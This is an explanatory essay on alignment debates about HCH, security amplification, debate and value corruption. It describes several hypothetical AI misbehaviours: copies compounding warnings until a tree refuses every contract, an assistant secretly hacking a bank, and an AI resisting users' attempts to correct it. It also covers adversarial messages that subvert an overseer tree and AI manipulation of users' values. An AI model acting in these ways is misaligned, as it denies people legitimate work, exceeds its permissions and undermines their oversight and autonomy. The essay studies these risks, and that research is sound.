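A tree of copies can also fail because of what the copies pass to one another. One entrant for the 2018 prize imagined an attacker who plants ideas in the assistants that lead them, many rounds later, to start a communist revolution. In February 2022 David Udell, a doctoral student in philosophy, examined this kind of failure in HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting copies of themselves. He focused on what he called adversarial questions, which lead a copy to reconsider its goals so thoroughly that it stops answering in good faith and starts manipulating the copies above it.

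Udell worried less about political arguments than about threats. Books have converted people to new causes, but he doubted that short messages could convert a well-chosen researcher who had been warned. A threat could arise if a copy used a powerful program to search for proofs, and the program returned a valid proof that someone would simulate and torture many copies of the researcher unless he obeyed. Nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this sort, but people have explored only a tiny part of all possible ideas. Udell thought it likely that some short text, perhaps even apparent nonsense, could change a person's goals.

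He proposed several remedies to use together:

- A rulebook would forbid the most dangerous methods, above all open-ended searches by computer, and would tell the copies to decline political questions and questions about decision theory.
- Limits on message length would make it harder for a corrupted copy to pass on whatever corrupted it.
- Additional copies would read the records of the others and remove any that seemed to have changed sides, which would roughly double the cost.
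- Saunders suggested to him that two AI systems might also debate whether a question was too manipulative for a copy to read.

Udell concluded that the problem was manageable, but only with a slower system that refuses to answer some questions. His case depends on the inference that, because human thinking has produced few ideas that overturn people's goals, a tree that thinks only in human ways should rarely come across one. That inference is reasonable for a small tree but weaker for HCH, which is supposed to do more thinking than all of humanity has done so far.

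Commenters found gaps in the individual remedies. A short message doesn't need to contain the whole argument, because it only has to make the reader ask for more. In the debate, each AI system wins by convincing the judge by any means, which is the danger the debate was meant to screen out. The objection to the rulebook was more basic. The reason to trust HCH is that it does what a trusted person would do, and a trusted person would break a rule in a serious enough emergency. If the copies follow the rules even then, they are no longer imitating the person, and there must be a new reason to trust them. If they don't, the rulebook fails in the unusual cases Udell wanted it for. Udell replied that for a first research assistant he would be satisfied with a meek system that simply worked on whatever it was asked. He agreed that a model would have difficulty drawing the right conclusions about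 cases missing from its training.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought Udell's comparison was somewhat misleading. Freak inputs that break a system are almost impossible to eliminate, but they probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary searches for them. Steiner expected more trouble from attractors, patterns that a system tends to return to by itself. In HCH, a copy that receives a slightly damaged version of such a pattern naturally repairs the damage before passing the message on.

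Suppose each handover leaves a message intact nine times in ten. A hypnotic string of symbols that stops working if it is changed at all has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 handovers and a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50. If the next copy repairs a damaged message nine times in ten, the pattern will be intact about 90 per cent of the time after any number of handovers. To spread when each copy asks ten others, a pattern must also take hold in more than one of the ten on average. If it takes hold in two, about a thousand copies will have it at the tenth level down.

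Steiner therefore expected the successful patterns to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. For example, the copy at the top of the contract tree might add "Be especially careful about risks" to its questions. Careful people respond to a warning by warning others, and a copy who gets a mild warning may well strengthen it. Twenty levels down, the copies only list dangers, and the group advises against every contract it sees, even though every copy is still trying to help. Testing single messages can't reveal this pattern, because the warning is harmless to anyone who reads it once, but running deep trees on ordinary questions might reveal it quickly. Steiner also thought that changes to the system could remove attractors more easily than they could remove freak inputs.

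Udell accepted the correction, provided that the tree creates no adversaries of its own. Dai then asked about adversaries outside the tree. A rival AI could search in ways the tree's rules forbid and find an innocent-looking message that leads some part of the tree to write the adversarial question itself, even though every copy followed the rules. Udell answered that he had been imagining a time before anyone with AI assistance could send messages into the tree, and that he hadn't expected his remedies to withstand such an attacker. The remedies might therefore protect a research group that chooses its own questions, but might not protect a company that gives the tree a contract written by a supplier's lawyer, since an outsider chose that text.

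## 2018 and after, what is lost when questions are cut small

A worker who reads only fragments is harder to attack, but also loses any skill that depends on seeing the whole. Wei Dai's example, as Christiano retells it in *universality and security amplification*, is a person who has learned to translate by seeing many English phrases next to their French versions. The person can use this knowledge only by reading a phrase and noticing what comes to mind, and cannot examine the skill and hand parts of it to assistants.

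Suppose the supply contract is in French, and clause 22 begins "Le client répond de toute perte". A translator who reads the whole sentence writes "The customer is liable for any loss" at once. A worker who sees only "répond" will probably report its usual meaning, "replies". Here "répond de" means "is liable for", so somebody has to suspect that the two words belong together. Translators know thousands of combinations like this, as well as subtler things about tone and emphasis, but could write down only a small part of what they know.

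### What the owner meant

Dai argued in his 2018 reply to Christiano that splitting up a request is itself a kind of translation. The worker turns the user's words into tasks, using knowledge that is just as hard to break into parts. If the company's owner asks "Can we sign this?", a colleague knows she is asking whether signing would be wise. A worker with a shallow grasp of the language might check whether she has the legal authority to sign. That worker wouldn't notice that the question has two meanings, so wouldn't ask which one she meant.

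He thought corrigibility had the same problem. Imagining himself as a corrigible assistant, he expected to form a picture of the user from everything he knew about her and about people in general. He would use it to interpret her request, then look for an action that served the request, respected her values and, above all, kept her in control. Most of this depends on knowledge and judgement that he could not inspect. Workers who see only fragments of a request can't apply that knowledge, whether the designers cut the request up for safety or because it was too long to read.

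A worker who sees a large piece of a question can use what people know about language and about each other, but the piece may contain the lawyer's paragraph. Small pieces keep the paragraph out, but they also prevent the worker from using the knowledge that made a person worth imitating. Dai could not see how an AI would learn corrigibility safely from pieces of either size.

Christiano replied that Dai was counting ordinary mistakes as failures of corrigibility. In Dai's example, he asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into his bank because it doesn't know he would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable assistant should be able to avoid. The AI would be incorrigible, he said, if it had kept the hack secret *because* Dai would have stopped it. That takes an active effort to avoid correction, which he thought designers could more plausibly rule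 out than ignorance. Dai accepted that he had misunderstood the term, but pointed out that Christiano's own post on corrigibility had listed helping the user make better decisions, which seems to require understanding the user. Christiano explained that he had meant helping to the best of the agent's ability, and called Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection.

The distinction saves part of the inductive argument, because an assistant can keep trying to help however little it understands. But an assistant that doesn't understand the owner may not realize when to consult her. Christiano thought simple signs would usually be enough, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources. An assistant can see that a binding agreement is serious without being able to judge whether it is a good one. These signs work for signing the contract but less well for a misleading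 summary of it, which uses few resources and looks like routine work.

Liam Donovan, a commenter, worried about cases of this second kind, in which people would recognize a deceptive action by intuition but an early tree of low-bandwidth workers would approve it. He suggested an experiment in which a malicious expert would recommend deceptive actions to an agent in a simulated environment, and workers without any context would have to catch every one. The reply was that the experiment would be interesting but nobody planned to run it.

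### Translating without a translator

Christiano's main reply to the translation example was to accept the loss. "I propose to go on breaking tasks down anyway," he wrote. Translation quality would fall with each round of amplification, until the overseer might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He cared instead about whether this overseer remained universal, so that large enough groups of copies could become arbitrarily capable. He acknowledged that such groups would still lack the knowledge to solve some problems that one person can solve.

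In the discussion with Dai, he sketched how such a group might still translate. The workers would first turn the French text into a representation of its meaning, then turn that into English. To find the meaning of a sentence, a worker would consider every way of dividing it in two. Other workers would list the plausible meanings of each half, and others again would judge how plausible each combination was. They would also ask whether a phrase was an idiom, or look up similar phrases in a database. This method has a fair chance of handling "répond de", because some worker will eventually receive those two words as a phrase and ask whether they form an idiom.

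Dai tested the method on an English sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still in class, which he chose for its subtle ambiguity. Christiano thought the workers would have to go much deeper to find the second reading. Dai's sentence has 20 words, so a worker can divide it in two in 19 places. Dividing the halves again, and so on down to single words, gives about 1.8 billion possible trees, although they contain only 210 different phrases. The size of the trees didn't trouble Christiano, because training never builds a whole tree. He required that learning all the subtasks should not be much harder than learning the task itself.

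Dai doubted that translation met this requirement. Machine learning models could already learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew they could not learn to apply linguistics, as the workers would. So amplification might require a model to learn a skill that is harder than the target skill. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on the method.

Dai then gave a harder case. A model might learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from examples. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would split the question into the steps of a simulation, which are much harder for a model to learn than the prediction. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would have to invent it first. Christiano answered that the workers only had to find whatever structure let an ordinary learning system make the prediction, without doing any quantum mechanics themselves.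 In some cases that structure would be an opaque rule that happened to work, and he would then need a separate argument that the rule was safe. Allowing such rules makes the method more capable, but it means relying on something nobody understands, when the method was attractive because people supplied the reasoning.

Correcting errors is difficult for the same reason. If a customer returns ten translations as wrong, training can adjust each of a neural network's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, but the tree has no such procedure. Saunders suggested tracing the mistake back from the final answer, asking at each step which subanswer should have been different. Dai replied that a programmer debugging translation software does this by judging whether each intermediate result sounds right, and that the workers can no longer judge French that way.

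Christiano would add the ten failures to a database that the workers consult, rather than repair trees in this way. He would then rely on whatever procedure the workers use to make decisions from the database. He was wary of searching for trees that simply gave good results, because that brings back "all the normal problems with ML". Yet he thought some trial and error was unavoidable. For example, someone who can observe only the inputs and outputs of a random circuit with 20 gates will eventually have to guess.

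### A picture reduced to one pixel

Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, quotes Christiano's evidence that workers could recognize a picture without seeing all of it, although this is another skill that seems to need the whole input at once. Christiano had played three rounds of a game, inspired by his colleague Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters who can see a picture try to persuade a judge who can't. One might claim that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first supports the claim with a simpler one, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to see. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily.

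The game shows that a claim about a whole picture can rest on facts simple enough for someone who never sees the picture to check. Suppose the picture has 64 by 64 pixels and each claim rests on four simpler ones. Six steps lead from "This is a cat" to one of the 4,096 pixels, so the judge can settle the dispute by following one path and checking one pixel. A liar has to defend a false claim at every step, and the judge can see that the last one is false.

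Christiano inferred that amplification could follow the same tree in reverse and classify the picture. This would take much more work, because the workers would start from all 4,096 pixels and build up 1,365 claims, the last of them about the cat. They would also have to know which claims were worth making. The honest debater mentions the ears because she can see a cat, but the workers have only fragments and must discover that some of them form an ear. Three rounds of a game between people with ordinary eyesight are evidence that such a tree exists, but little evidence about whether workers without that skill could find it.

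Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) built a separate proposal on this game. Their paper, *AI safety via debate*, suggested training AI systems to argue against each other in short statements before a human judge. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later post, relates this to the theory of computation. A judge with limited time can check a single adviser's answer only if it comes with a short proof. Debate lets the judge supervise harder problems because an opponent can attack the answer. Irving and colleagues showed that with enough turns, such a judge can supervise every problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that both debaters play as well as possible, so it again relies on the debaters' skill.

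OpenAI first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a judge that saw only a few pixels chosen by the debaters. When the judge saw six of the 784 pixels in each picture, the debates raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This is good evidence that opponents can pick out revealing pixels. But the judge was a classifier that had already learned what digits look like, so the experiment doesn't test whether a judge that has lost the ability to recognize digits could get it back by following rules.

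A pixel is also unusually easy to check. In discussions of a version with cats and dogs, one commenter noted that each debater could dictate the whole picture and then name one pixel that the other had described falsely. The honest debater would always win, but only because the game has no penalty for long statements, whereas in real use the judge's time is the main constraint. Many disputes also don't reduce to anything as easy to check as a pixel. If two advisers disagree about whether the owner would mind a misleading summary, their simpler claims will be about what she values and how she understands words. Dai thought people could make those judgements only as a whole.

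### Asking someone who knows French

Christiano's second answer was to get the lost skill from outside. The workers might no longer know French, but they could learn to use a dictionary, a collection of translated texts or a human translator. Training could then store what they had learned in the model's internal state, which might hold as much knowledge as an ordinary model's. He acknowledged that outside sources bring risks. He thought this approach left the problem unsolved but might isolate it from the problem of training the agent.

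Dai objected that the early workers would do little more than carry out literal instructions, so he did not see why anyone should use them to learn from outside sources when ordinary machine learning could do so directly. When Dai asked a similar question about learning people's values, Christiano answered that amplification might produce a model of the world that people could understand, since people would have supplied the reasoning that made it accurate. Dai had trouble seeing how the model would remain understandable after distillation. Christiano expected trainers to check the compressed model by unpacking its contents into messages again. He had described how this might work but had not shown that it did.

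Dai also objected that using outside people recreates the dilemma. If the translator reads the whole contract, the lawyer's paragraph may corrupt the translator, and the AI then learns from that translator. But if the translator reads one word at a time, the AI doesn't learn how to translate.

I would be wrong to treat the two situations as identical, however, because isolation has some value.

A corrupted overseer passes the fault to every copy of the next model, while a corrupted translator spoils only one translation. The workers could also send the contract to three translators, or ask someone else to translate the English back into French, and compare the results. These checks catch a translator's mistake but not an attack that works on nearly every translator, and workers who know no French cannot notice such an attack on their own. Christiano's answer therefore protects the training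 better than it protects the company that asked about the contract.

### Competitive with what

His third answer was to narrow the goal. According to Saunders, Christiano claimed only that the method would produce an agent as capable as some known but unsafe learning algorithm. He did not claim that it could solve every problem a person can, or that it would never misunderstand its users. His examples of unsafe algorithms were reinforcement learning and the kind of search AlphaGo Zero used. If an agent trained by reinforcement learning couldn't do a task, he accepted that amplification could fail at it too.

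He required the extra resources needed to make a system safe to become a smaller and smaller fraction of the total as systems grew. If the extra amount were the square root of the original, for example, it would add 10 per cent to a system that uses 100 units and 0.1 per cent to one that uses a million. He would have been pessimistic if the overhead stayed a fixed proportion of the original, even if it only doubled the resources needed, and he would have regarded an overhead that grew faster than the system as doom.

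Dai asked how amplification would match a learning system that develops something like creative insight, since people can't say where their own insights come from. Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can acquire the ability, amplification from a small core can too, by repeating the cycle of search and imitation that trained AlphaGo Zero. The difficulty was doing this without also creating an optimizer that works against its users.

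Dai also had a technical doubt about the search. Suppose a model finds short strings of zeros and ones that pass a test by using a rule it has learned for guessing the first digit. To find a longer string, a worker has to choose the first digit and leave the rest to the model, but the model's rule doesn't help with that choice unless the worker knows the rule. Saunders suggested asking the model how likely each first digit was to lead to a solution, much as a Go program estimates its chances from a position. This works for rules that can be expressed as such an estimate, but Dai pointed out that some can't, and Saunders was not sure that his suggestion solved the whole problem.

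The larger dispute was about which competing systems the method should be compared with. Cotra had written that the method was meant to keep an AI aligned while matching the best performance available. Dai argued that it could do only one or the other. If the designers cut tasks finely enough to be safe, a rival who used the same method with larger pieces would have a better system, but using larger pieces would leave their own system open to attack. He thought it was a kind of cheating to compare the safe version only with algorithms that were not allowed to learn from people in large pieces.

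Christiano answered that imitating human experts raises different problems from reinforcement learning, and that he didn't think all of them had clean answers. He compared people who might pass on something harmful to a radio message from hostile aliens. He said anyone who learns from such a source has a problem, with or without AI, and has to solve it by studying the source. He granted that his own definition of alignment would count this as an alignment problem, and that Cotra's description was slightly misleading if humans were such a source, but he didn't consider the problem particularly important.

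This reply is consistent, but in it Christiano concedes most of Dai's criticism. Christiano had defended a claim about matching certain algorithms, while Dai had asked about matching the best AI that a careless competitor could build. The gap between these standards has widened since 2018, because today's language models get much of their ability from reading human writing in long, connected passages. A method that is competitive only with systems that don't learn this way is much less competitive than it first seemed.

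### Training against the worst case

If cutting questions into small pieces loses too much, the designers could let the overseer read whole documents and try to make the final model safe by other means. Christiano wanted two separate guarantees from a model. It should perform well on average on the kinds of input that appear in training, and it should never actively work against its users, even on the strangest input. Saunders had reported training for the second guarantee as a fallback that might make the final agent secure even though its overseer was not.

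Christiano discussed three techniques for this. In adversarial training, an opponent searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the trainers correct its behaviour. Verification means trying to prove that the model behaves acceptably on every input in a range. Transparency means examining the model's internal workings for signs of trouble. For the supply contract, an opponent might write thousands of misleading paragraphs, and the trainers would penalize the model whenever one of them led it to hide clause 22.

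Somebody still has to recognize that hiding the clause is unacceptable, and an overseer who has just read the paragraph on page 31 may approve of hiding it. The fallback needs a judge who can identify very bad behaviour even when the ordinary overseer can't judge the advice. Christiano hoped this would be easier, since a wrong guess about the user's wishes is tolerable if the model treats it as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He was optimistic that some combination of techniques would let a smarter overseer recognize the serious failures and models learn to avoid them, but he also wrote that it "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

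### Fewer mentions

Christiano later added an undated note to his 2016 post on security amplification, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He probably wrote it after early 2018, when he was still basing his complexity argument on meta-execution without such a warning. He gave no reason. His concession that a group can misbehave even when every member means well would be sufficient, as would the loss of skills that Dai described, but we can only guess whether he had either in mind.

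The words "on its own" mean that meta-execution could still be useful as part of a larger method, perhaps combined with training against the worst case. Christiano had not described such a combination in enough detail for anyone to test it. In comments on a later overview of iterated amplification, he still described the approach's aim as a competitive AI that tries to do what people want.

The reader who found only one passing mention of security amplification or meta-execution in three years was commenting on the February 2019 Alignment Forum copy of the post. That copy uses both terms throughout, so the three years presumably began after it appeared, which would date the comment to 2022 or later. The reader wondered whether researchers no longer considered the problem important, had found it too hard, or had too many other problems to work on. The only reply, about bureaucracies, explained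 one person's doubts, which is not enough to tell which of these reasons was right.

Christiano's general outlook seems to have changed less than the amount of attention his proposals received. In the 2018 discussions, Dai asked him to explain his optimism, since he expected AI risk to reduce the future's value by only 10 to 20 per cent. In a December 2021 interview for AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. That figure covers every approach to the problem, so it doesn't show how confident he still was in meta-execution.

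## Human safety and value corruption, 2018 to 2026

Security amplification aims to protect the overseer who trains an assistant, but it does not protect the person who later uses the assistant. When a company's owner asks the assistant about a supply contract, she reads the whole answer herself, with no group of copies to notice if a sentence in it changes what she wants.

In December 2018 Wei Dai published two short posts about human overseers. He thought that many known faults of AI systems probably have counterparts in people, which he called human safety problems. His main example was value corruption, a change in a person's values that the person would not have endorsed beforehand. Dai wrote that designers should not assume people are safe and then try to prove by induction that the increasingly powerful systems those people train are safe too. Christiano's argument for corrigibility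 has this form.

### Good judgement in a small region

Trained models are known to do badly in many cases after a distributional shift, a change from the conditions they learned in. They are also known to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that look ordinary to people but make the model give a wildly wrong answer. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of either weakness. Evolution "designed" people with little foresight, and he thought parts of the mind work much like trained models.

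A model can have these weaknesses and still look almost perfect in tests. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million more. But its learned boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it still misclassified some points on the spheres.

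Dai had previously thought that people have something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. By late 2018 he thought it more likely that people behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. This matters for security amplification because Christiano started from the idea that a careful person is already fairly secure. Christiano's proposed red team would probably draw most of its questions from that region, so it might find no attacks and still learn little about how people behave outside it.

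Christiano asked what the analogy added. He accepted that people have inputs on which they behave badly, but he thought the details of the problem and the available solutions were quite different from those for machine learning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Dai's posts for a newsletter, also thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and know what they don't know, so they should often be able to tell when a question is too strange for a quick answer. He noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, while adversarial examples defeat models very close to their training data.

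Shah's point is a good reason to doubt that the region is small for questions of fact. An engineer who reasons badly about an unfamiliar bridge eventually sees it fail. Shah's point is less reassuring about values, because someone who adopts a bad value in an unfamiliar situation may never see any sign of failure. Dai hadn't measured the region's size either, so his claim is best read as a reason for caution about an assumption nobody has tested.

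### Corruption by a helpful assistant

In the first of Dai's two problems, the assistant is honest and means no harm. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them something that part of their motivation cannot resist, such as a much stronger version of today's video games or social media. If they asked it for moral advice, it might sincerely give them a wrong but extremely persuasive argument, like the ones Christiano had worried about showing to an overseer.

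Dai also suggested that an assistant trying to find out what people most want could in effect be searching for adversarial examples in their values. Suppose the assistant shows the company's owner 1,000 plans and carries out the one she rates highest. A plan's real merit is the rating she would give it after long reflection, and merits typically differ from the average by about one point. Her ratings are typically off by one point for 900 familiar plans, and by ten points for the other 100 because they are so strange. If merits and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the results are roughly as follows.

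| | Her rating, in points above average | Real merit, in points above average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated familiar plan | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Highest-rated strange plan | 25 | 0.25 |

The assistant chooses the strange plan, which is only about a ninth as far above average as the best-looking familiar one. Nobody has deceived her, and on average she rates the strange plans no higher than the familiar ones, but the search favours plans that she overrates. If she then lives with the plan for a few years and gets used to it, her values may change to fit it.

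Dai acknowledged that new technologies would cause some of these problems even without AI. He expected AI to make them much worse by speeding up the technologies more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them.

### Corruption on purpose

His second problem arises when many AI systems serve different owners, or nobody. Anyone with such a system has a reason to use it to change other people's values, even if the victims lose more than the manipulator gains. For example, if the supplier can make $10,000 by persuading the owner to care less about her company's independence, the supplier profits even if the change costs her $100,000.

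Dai thought attackers would have an advantage because their task is easy to measure. An AI can check whether the target has accepted the new values or begun to behave more usefully, and learn from the result. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and no one has a reliable way to label examples of each. Christiano agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values.

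Even a fairly accurate filter would block many honest messages. Suppose the owner receives 1,000 messages a month that might affect her values, and ten are manipulative. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the manipulative ones and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the others will stop nine manipulative messages and 99 honest ones. Blocking everything would be safer, but she would have to block her friends too, since any of them might be repeating what another AI told them. Dai thought this isolation would badly damage a person's moral development.

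In a related discussion, one participant suggested matching the defence to the attack. If a message would lead the user to a false conclusion, the user's AI could explain the mistake, and if the message was a threat, the AI could help her follow her preferred policy for dealing with threats. Another participant asked how the AI would work out how far a message had moved her from ideal deliberation. This participant was describing an attack that would look like a normal conversation about philosophy, with no threat and perhaps no single statement that the defending AI could identify as false.

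People with simple values have a further advantage. Someone who is certain that they want only to maximize the glory of a god can tell an AI to block every message that might change this goal. Dai was unsure what was right and wanted to keep learning, so he couldn't do the same, and in a contest between them only he would be open to persuasion.

Shah saw this as one case of a larger danger, that competing superintelligent systems might do terrible things even if each is aligned with its owner. He asked why value corruption deserved special attention and said he would rather avoid such competition, though he admitted this looked very hard. Dai replied that the larger danger might have a separate solution, since AI systems might be able to merge in a way that each could verify. But the terms of a merger would probably reflect how much power each side had beforehand. If half the population began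 with complex, uncertain values and manipulation converted a fifth of that half, a merger that counted everyone equally would give those values 40 per cent of the weight instead of 50.

Dai said that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. His answer shows how hard an agreement against manipulation would be to keep, since most people think that somebody else's values are very likely wrong.

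### Learning from people in a safe place

Dai thought AI designers had an obligation to avoid making human safety problems worse, and an opportunity to reduce them. His most developed proposal relies on idealized humans, such as whole-brain emulations (detailed computer copies of people's brains) living together in a familiar and supportive virtual world. Nothing there can manipulate them, and they don't meet strange situations before they are ready.

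The AI's ultimate goal would refer to the values these idealized humans would settle on after long reflection. Running the emulations would take far too much computation, so at first the AI would learn from real people as a means to that goal. If those people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do directly from its ultimate goal. Dai said a hint from Vladimir Nesov led to the idea.

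Dai wanted such an AI to assume that real people might become corrupted at any time without its noticing, and to resist any attempt by them to change its ultimate goal. This conflicts directly with corrigibility. If the owner tells the AI to stop, it has to consider whether she is giving the order because someone has corrupted her. The proposal protects against corrupted users, but it also makes the designers' own mistakes much harder to correct. If they have described the idealized humans badly, the AI will resist the people who try to fix the description.

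Shah's first objection was that people who reflect in comfort may misjudge experiences they have never had. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation method, agreed to try it, and quickly changed his mind. Christiano and Dai answered that idealized humans could also choose to have such an experience, once they had found a safe way to do it. Shah then withdrew his claim that he would trust the real people more. It remains possible that an idealized human might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently because of it, as Vladimir Slepnev had pointed out, or might look after their own interests and neglect those of the real person.

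Dai's more ambitious suggestion was to work out what doing philosophy involves and teach that to an AI, which could then find out for itself what is good. Shah was pessimistic because thousands of years of effort have produced little agreement about what is good. Dai replied that few people had worked on the narrower question of what philosophy is, and that thousands of years of human thought are a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could do. But he recognized that the narrower question is itself philosophical. If people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI may not be much help.

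Third, Dai worried that under several approaches to alignment, AI would mainly speed up work that resembles the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of levels into which computer scientists sort hard problems. Near the bottom are problems like sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. At higher levels, checking a solution can involve considering every possible objection, then the answers to each objection, and so on. If moral philosophy belongs higher up, or outside the hierarchy altogether, people would gain new technologies faster than they learned how to use them well.

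Christiano shared a version of this concern. In comments on a 2018 post by Stuart Armstrong, he wrote that AI might surpass people most at tasks with rapid feedback, and that moral competence was among the abilities that could fall behind. He thought iterated amplification and debate might be good ways to deal with this.

### Can values be wrong about themselves?

One commenter asked Dai how human values could have adversarial examples. An image classifier that calls a cat a truck is wrong because there is a fact about what the picture shows. In alignment, a person's values are supposed to be the standard, so the commenter asked what could show that they are wrong.

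Dai replied that our values probably make sense only in a small range of situations and behave more or less randomly elsewhere, and that it doesn't seem right to treat this random behaviour as somebody's real values. The commenter was not convinced, and expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. If someone then persuaded the commenter to prefer one, the commenter's knowledge of the situation might have changed rather than their values.

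This led Dai to refine his view. He suggested that our values apply to our mental models of the world. If a situation is strange enough, we may be unable to form a model of it, which leaves our values with nothing to apply to. He also thought the process that builds these models could be fooled. For instance, a charity that achieves very little might work like an adversarial example for the part of the mind that estimates how much our actions help others.

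For example, the contract's owner might have always wanted to protect her company and the twelve people who work there, and until now any decision that was good for one was good for the other. An AI then offers to run the company with no employees. Her past choices don't settle which of the two she cares about more, because she never had to choose between them. She may accept the offer if the AI describes it as a way to save the company, but refuse if the AI describes it as dismissing her staff. Either answer can then become her settled view.

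The commenter is right that neither answer contradicts values she already had, so it is misleading to call one of them an error. But the AI has still decided the matter by choosing a description, and she might have objected if she had known. Dai's argument therefore holds even if there is no hidden fact about her true values, as long as there is some way she would rather settle the question, such as thinking about it with her staff before the AI puts it in its own words.

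### Instinct and reflection as checks

Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as one of people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter argued the opposite, that reflection is dangerous and instinct keeps it in check. In the commenter's example, someone has a grand theory of society that calls for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and only the feeling that so much killing is wrong stops them.

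Dai answered with a thought experiment in which a computer game accidentally produces a species of creatures that seem to be conscious. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether it matters if they save it first, if they ever intend to resume it, or if other computers are running identical copies of the creatures. Instinct developed in a world without such questions, so it isn't a reliable guide to them. Always leaving the game on doesn't avoid the problem, because that might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

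Dai soon suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other. When they disagree, people feel confused and may slow down. This works only if instinct and reflection don't fail together. Motivated reasoning can push both in the same direction, and sometimes people are so sure of one that they override the other. Dai suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults could be cases in which human manipulators had got past both checks, and he doubted that the checks would hold against a much more powerful manipulator.

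He asked whether researchers had tried something similar with models, having different kinds check one another. Shah reported that adversarial examples tend to work on several kinds of deep-learning model at once, so combining such models mostly doesn't help. Quite different methods, which work more like comparing a picture with the most similar known pictures, seemed harder to fool. If the comparison with people holds, two friends from the same background may protect the owner less than one adviser who thinks very differently.

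### Would an aligned assistant know better?

The commenter who asked how values could be wrong also raised a more practical objection, that an AI aligned with Dai won't want to corrupt his values if he doesn't want anyone to corrupt them. The commenter added that if Dai has thought of the danger, a far more intelligent AI will surely think of it too.

Dai's first answer was that other people may care less about value corruption than he does, and under some alignment schemes their AI systems would care no more than they did. He thought such indifference was probably a mistake that everyone would gain from correcting.

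His second answer applies even to someone who cares a great deal. The AI may face choices that it cannot make without knowing more about what the user wants, and it may be unable to ask without influencing the answer. In the example of the offer to run the company without staff, any description that the owner can understand leaves something out. The AI may corrupt her values if it goes ahead with such a description, even if it tries hard not to, but a competitor may take the company's customers if it waits until it finds a neutral one.

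The commenter called this a problem of knowledge, since the AI has to weigh the downside of waiting against the benefit of learning more. This description is correct but doesn't make the choice easier. An AI that shares the owner's wish not to be corrupted won't deliberately manipulate her, but it may still lack the skill to avoid manipulating her by accident.

### Corrigible to whom?

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, argued that Christiano's version of corrigibility, which leaves the user in control, can't rule out manipulation without first settling what the user values. His example is a valet who serves an ageing billionaire. The billionaire wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews, but he won't have time to see every album. The valet can influence the will just by putting certain photographs on top. A fair selection seems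 better, but the case gets harder if the billionaire wants to choose a good charity and has only vague ideas about what makes one good, because whatever the valet explains first will shape what the billionaire ends up wanting.

A list of forbidden methods, such as lies, threats and emotional abuse, is easy to write, but Armstrong thought it was useless if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. He concluded that designers would have to judge the AI by comparing what it had led the person to believe and value with some ideal result. This would require a theory of human values, which corrigibility had seemed to make unnecessary.

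Christiano answered that the AI's purpose matters more than how pleasant the conversation is. If he asks the AI what it is trying to achieve and it admits that it wants to change his values, he can tell it to stop. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions will probably expose inconsistencies, unless the AI keeps up an elaborate set of lies. He thought this made corrigibility easier to define, because an AI that answers honestly is very different from one that keeps up such lies. Armstrong replied that the valet could truthfully say he was doing his best to help the billionaire write his will. Shah suggested that the valet should describe the arguments that might persuade the billionaire and ask him which ones he would approve of the valet using.

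Dai then described an AI that would pass Christiano's test. It openly tells the user that he should probably value something new, and offers to go through the arguments on both sides. It answers every question honestly, so questioning it never reveals a lie. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. Its effort to present them clearly also makes them very convincing, and the user ends up with a mistaken value.

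This raises the question of whether the AI should obey the user as she was when the conversation began or as she is when it ends. Christiano said it should obey the current user, because only then does it keep correcting itself towards what the user wants. Dai pointed out that what the AI aims for can then shift as the user's values change. Suppose a user rates how much she values growth from 0 to 100, and regards a one-point change in a week as ordinary thinking. An AI with a slight bias that moves her one point every week will have moved her 52 points in a year, even though she approved every step and the AI correctly followed her latest wishes each week.

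Christiano granted that both the user and the AI could change the user's values. He wanted the AI to influence those values only in the way the user wants, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way. An AI could also follow Dai's reasoning and be cautious about irreversible decisions. Dai doubted that users have clear wishes about how their values should change. If they don't, the AI's own habits will largely determine how those values change. He also doubted that caution about values would work when everything else was changing fast.

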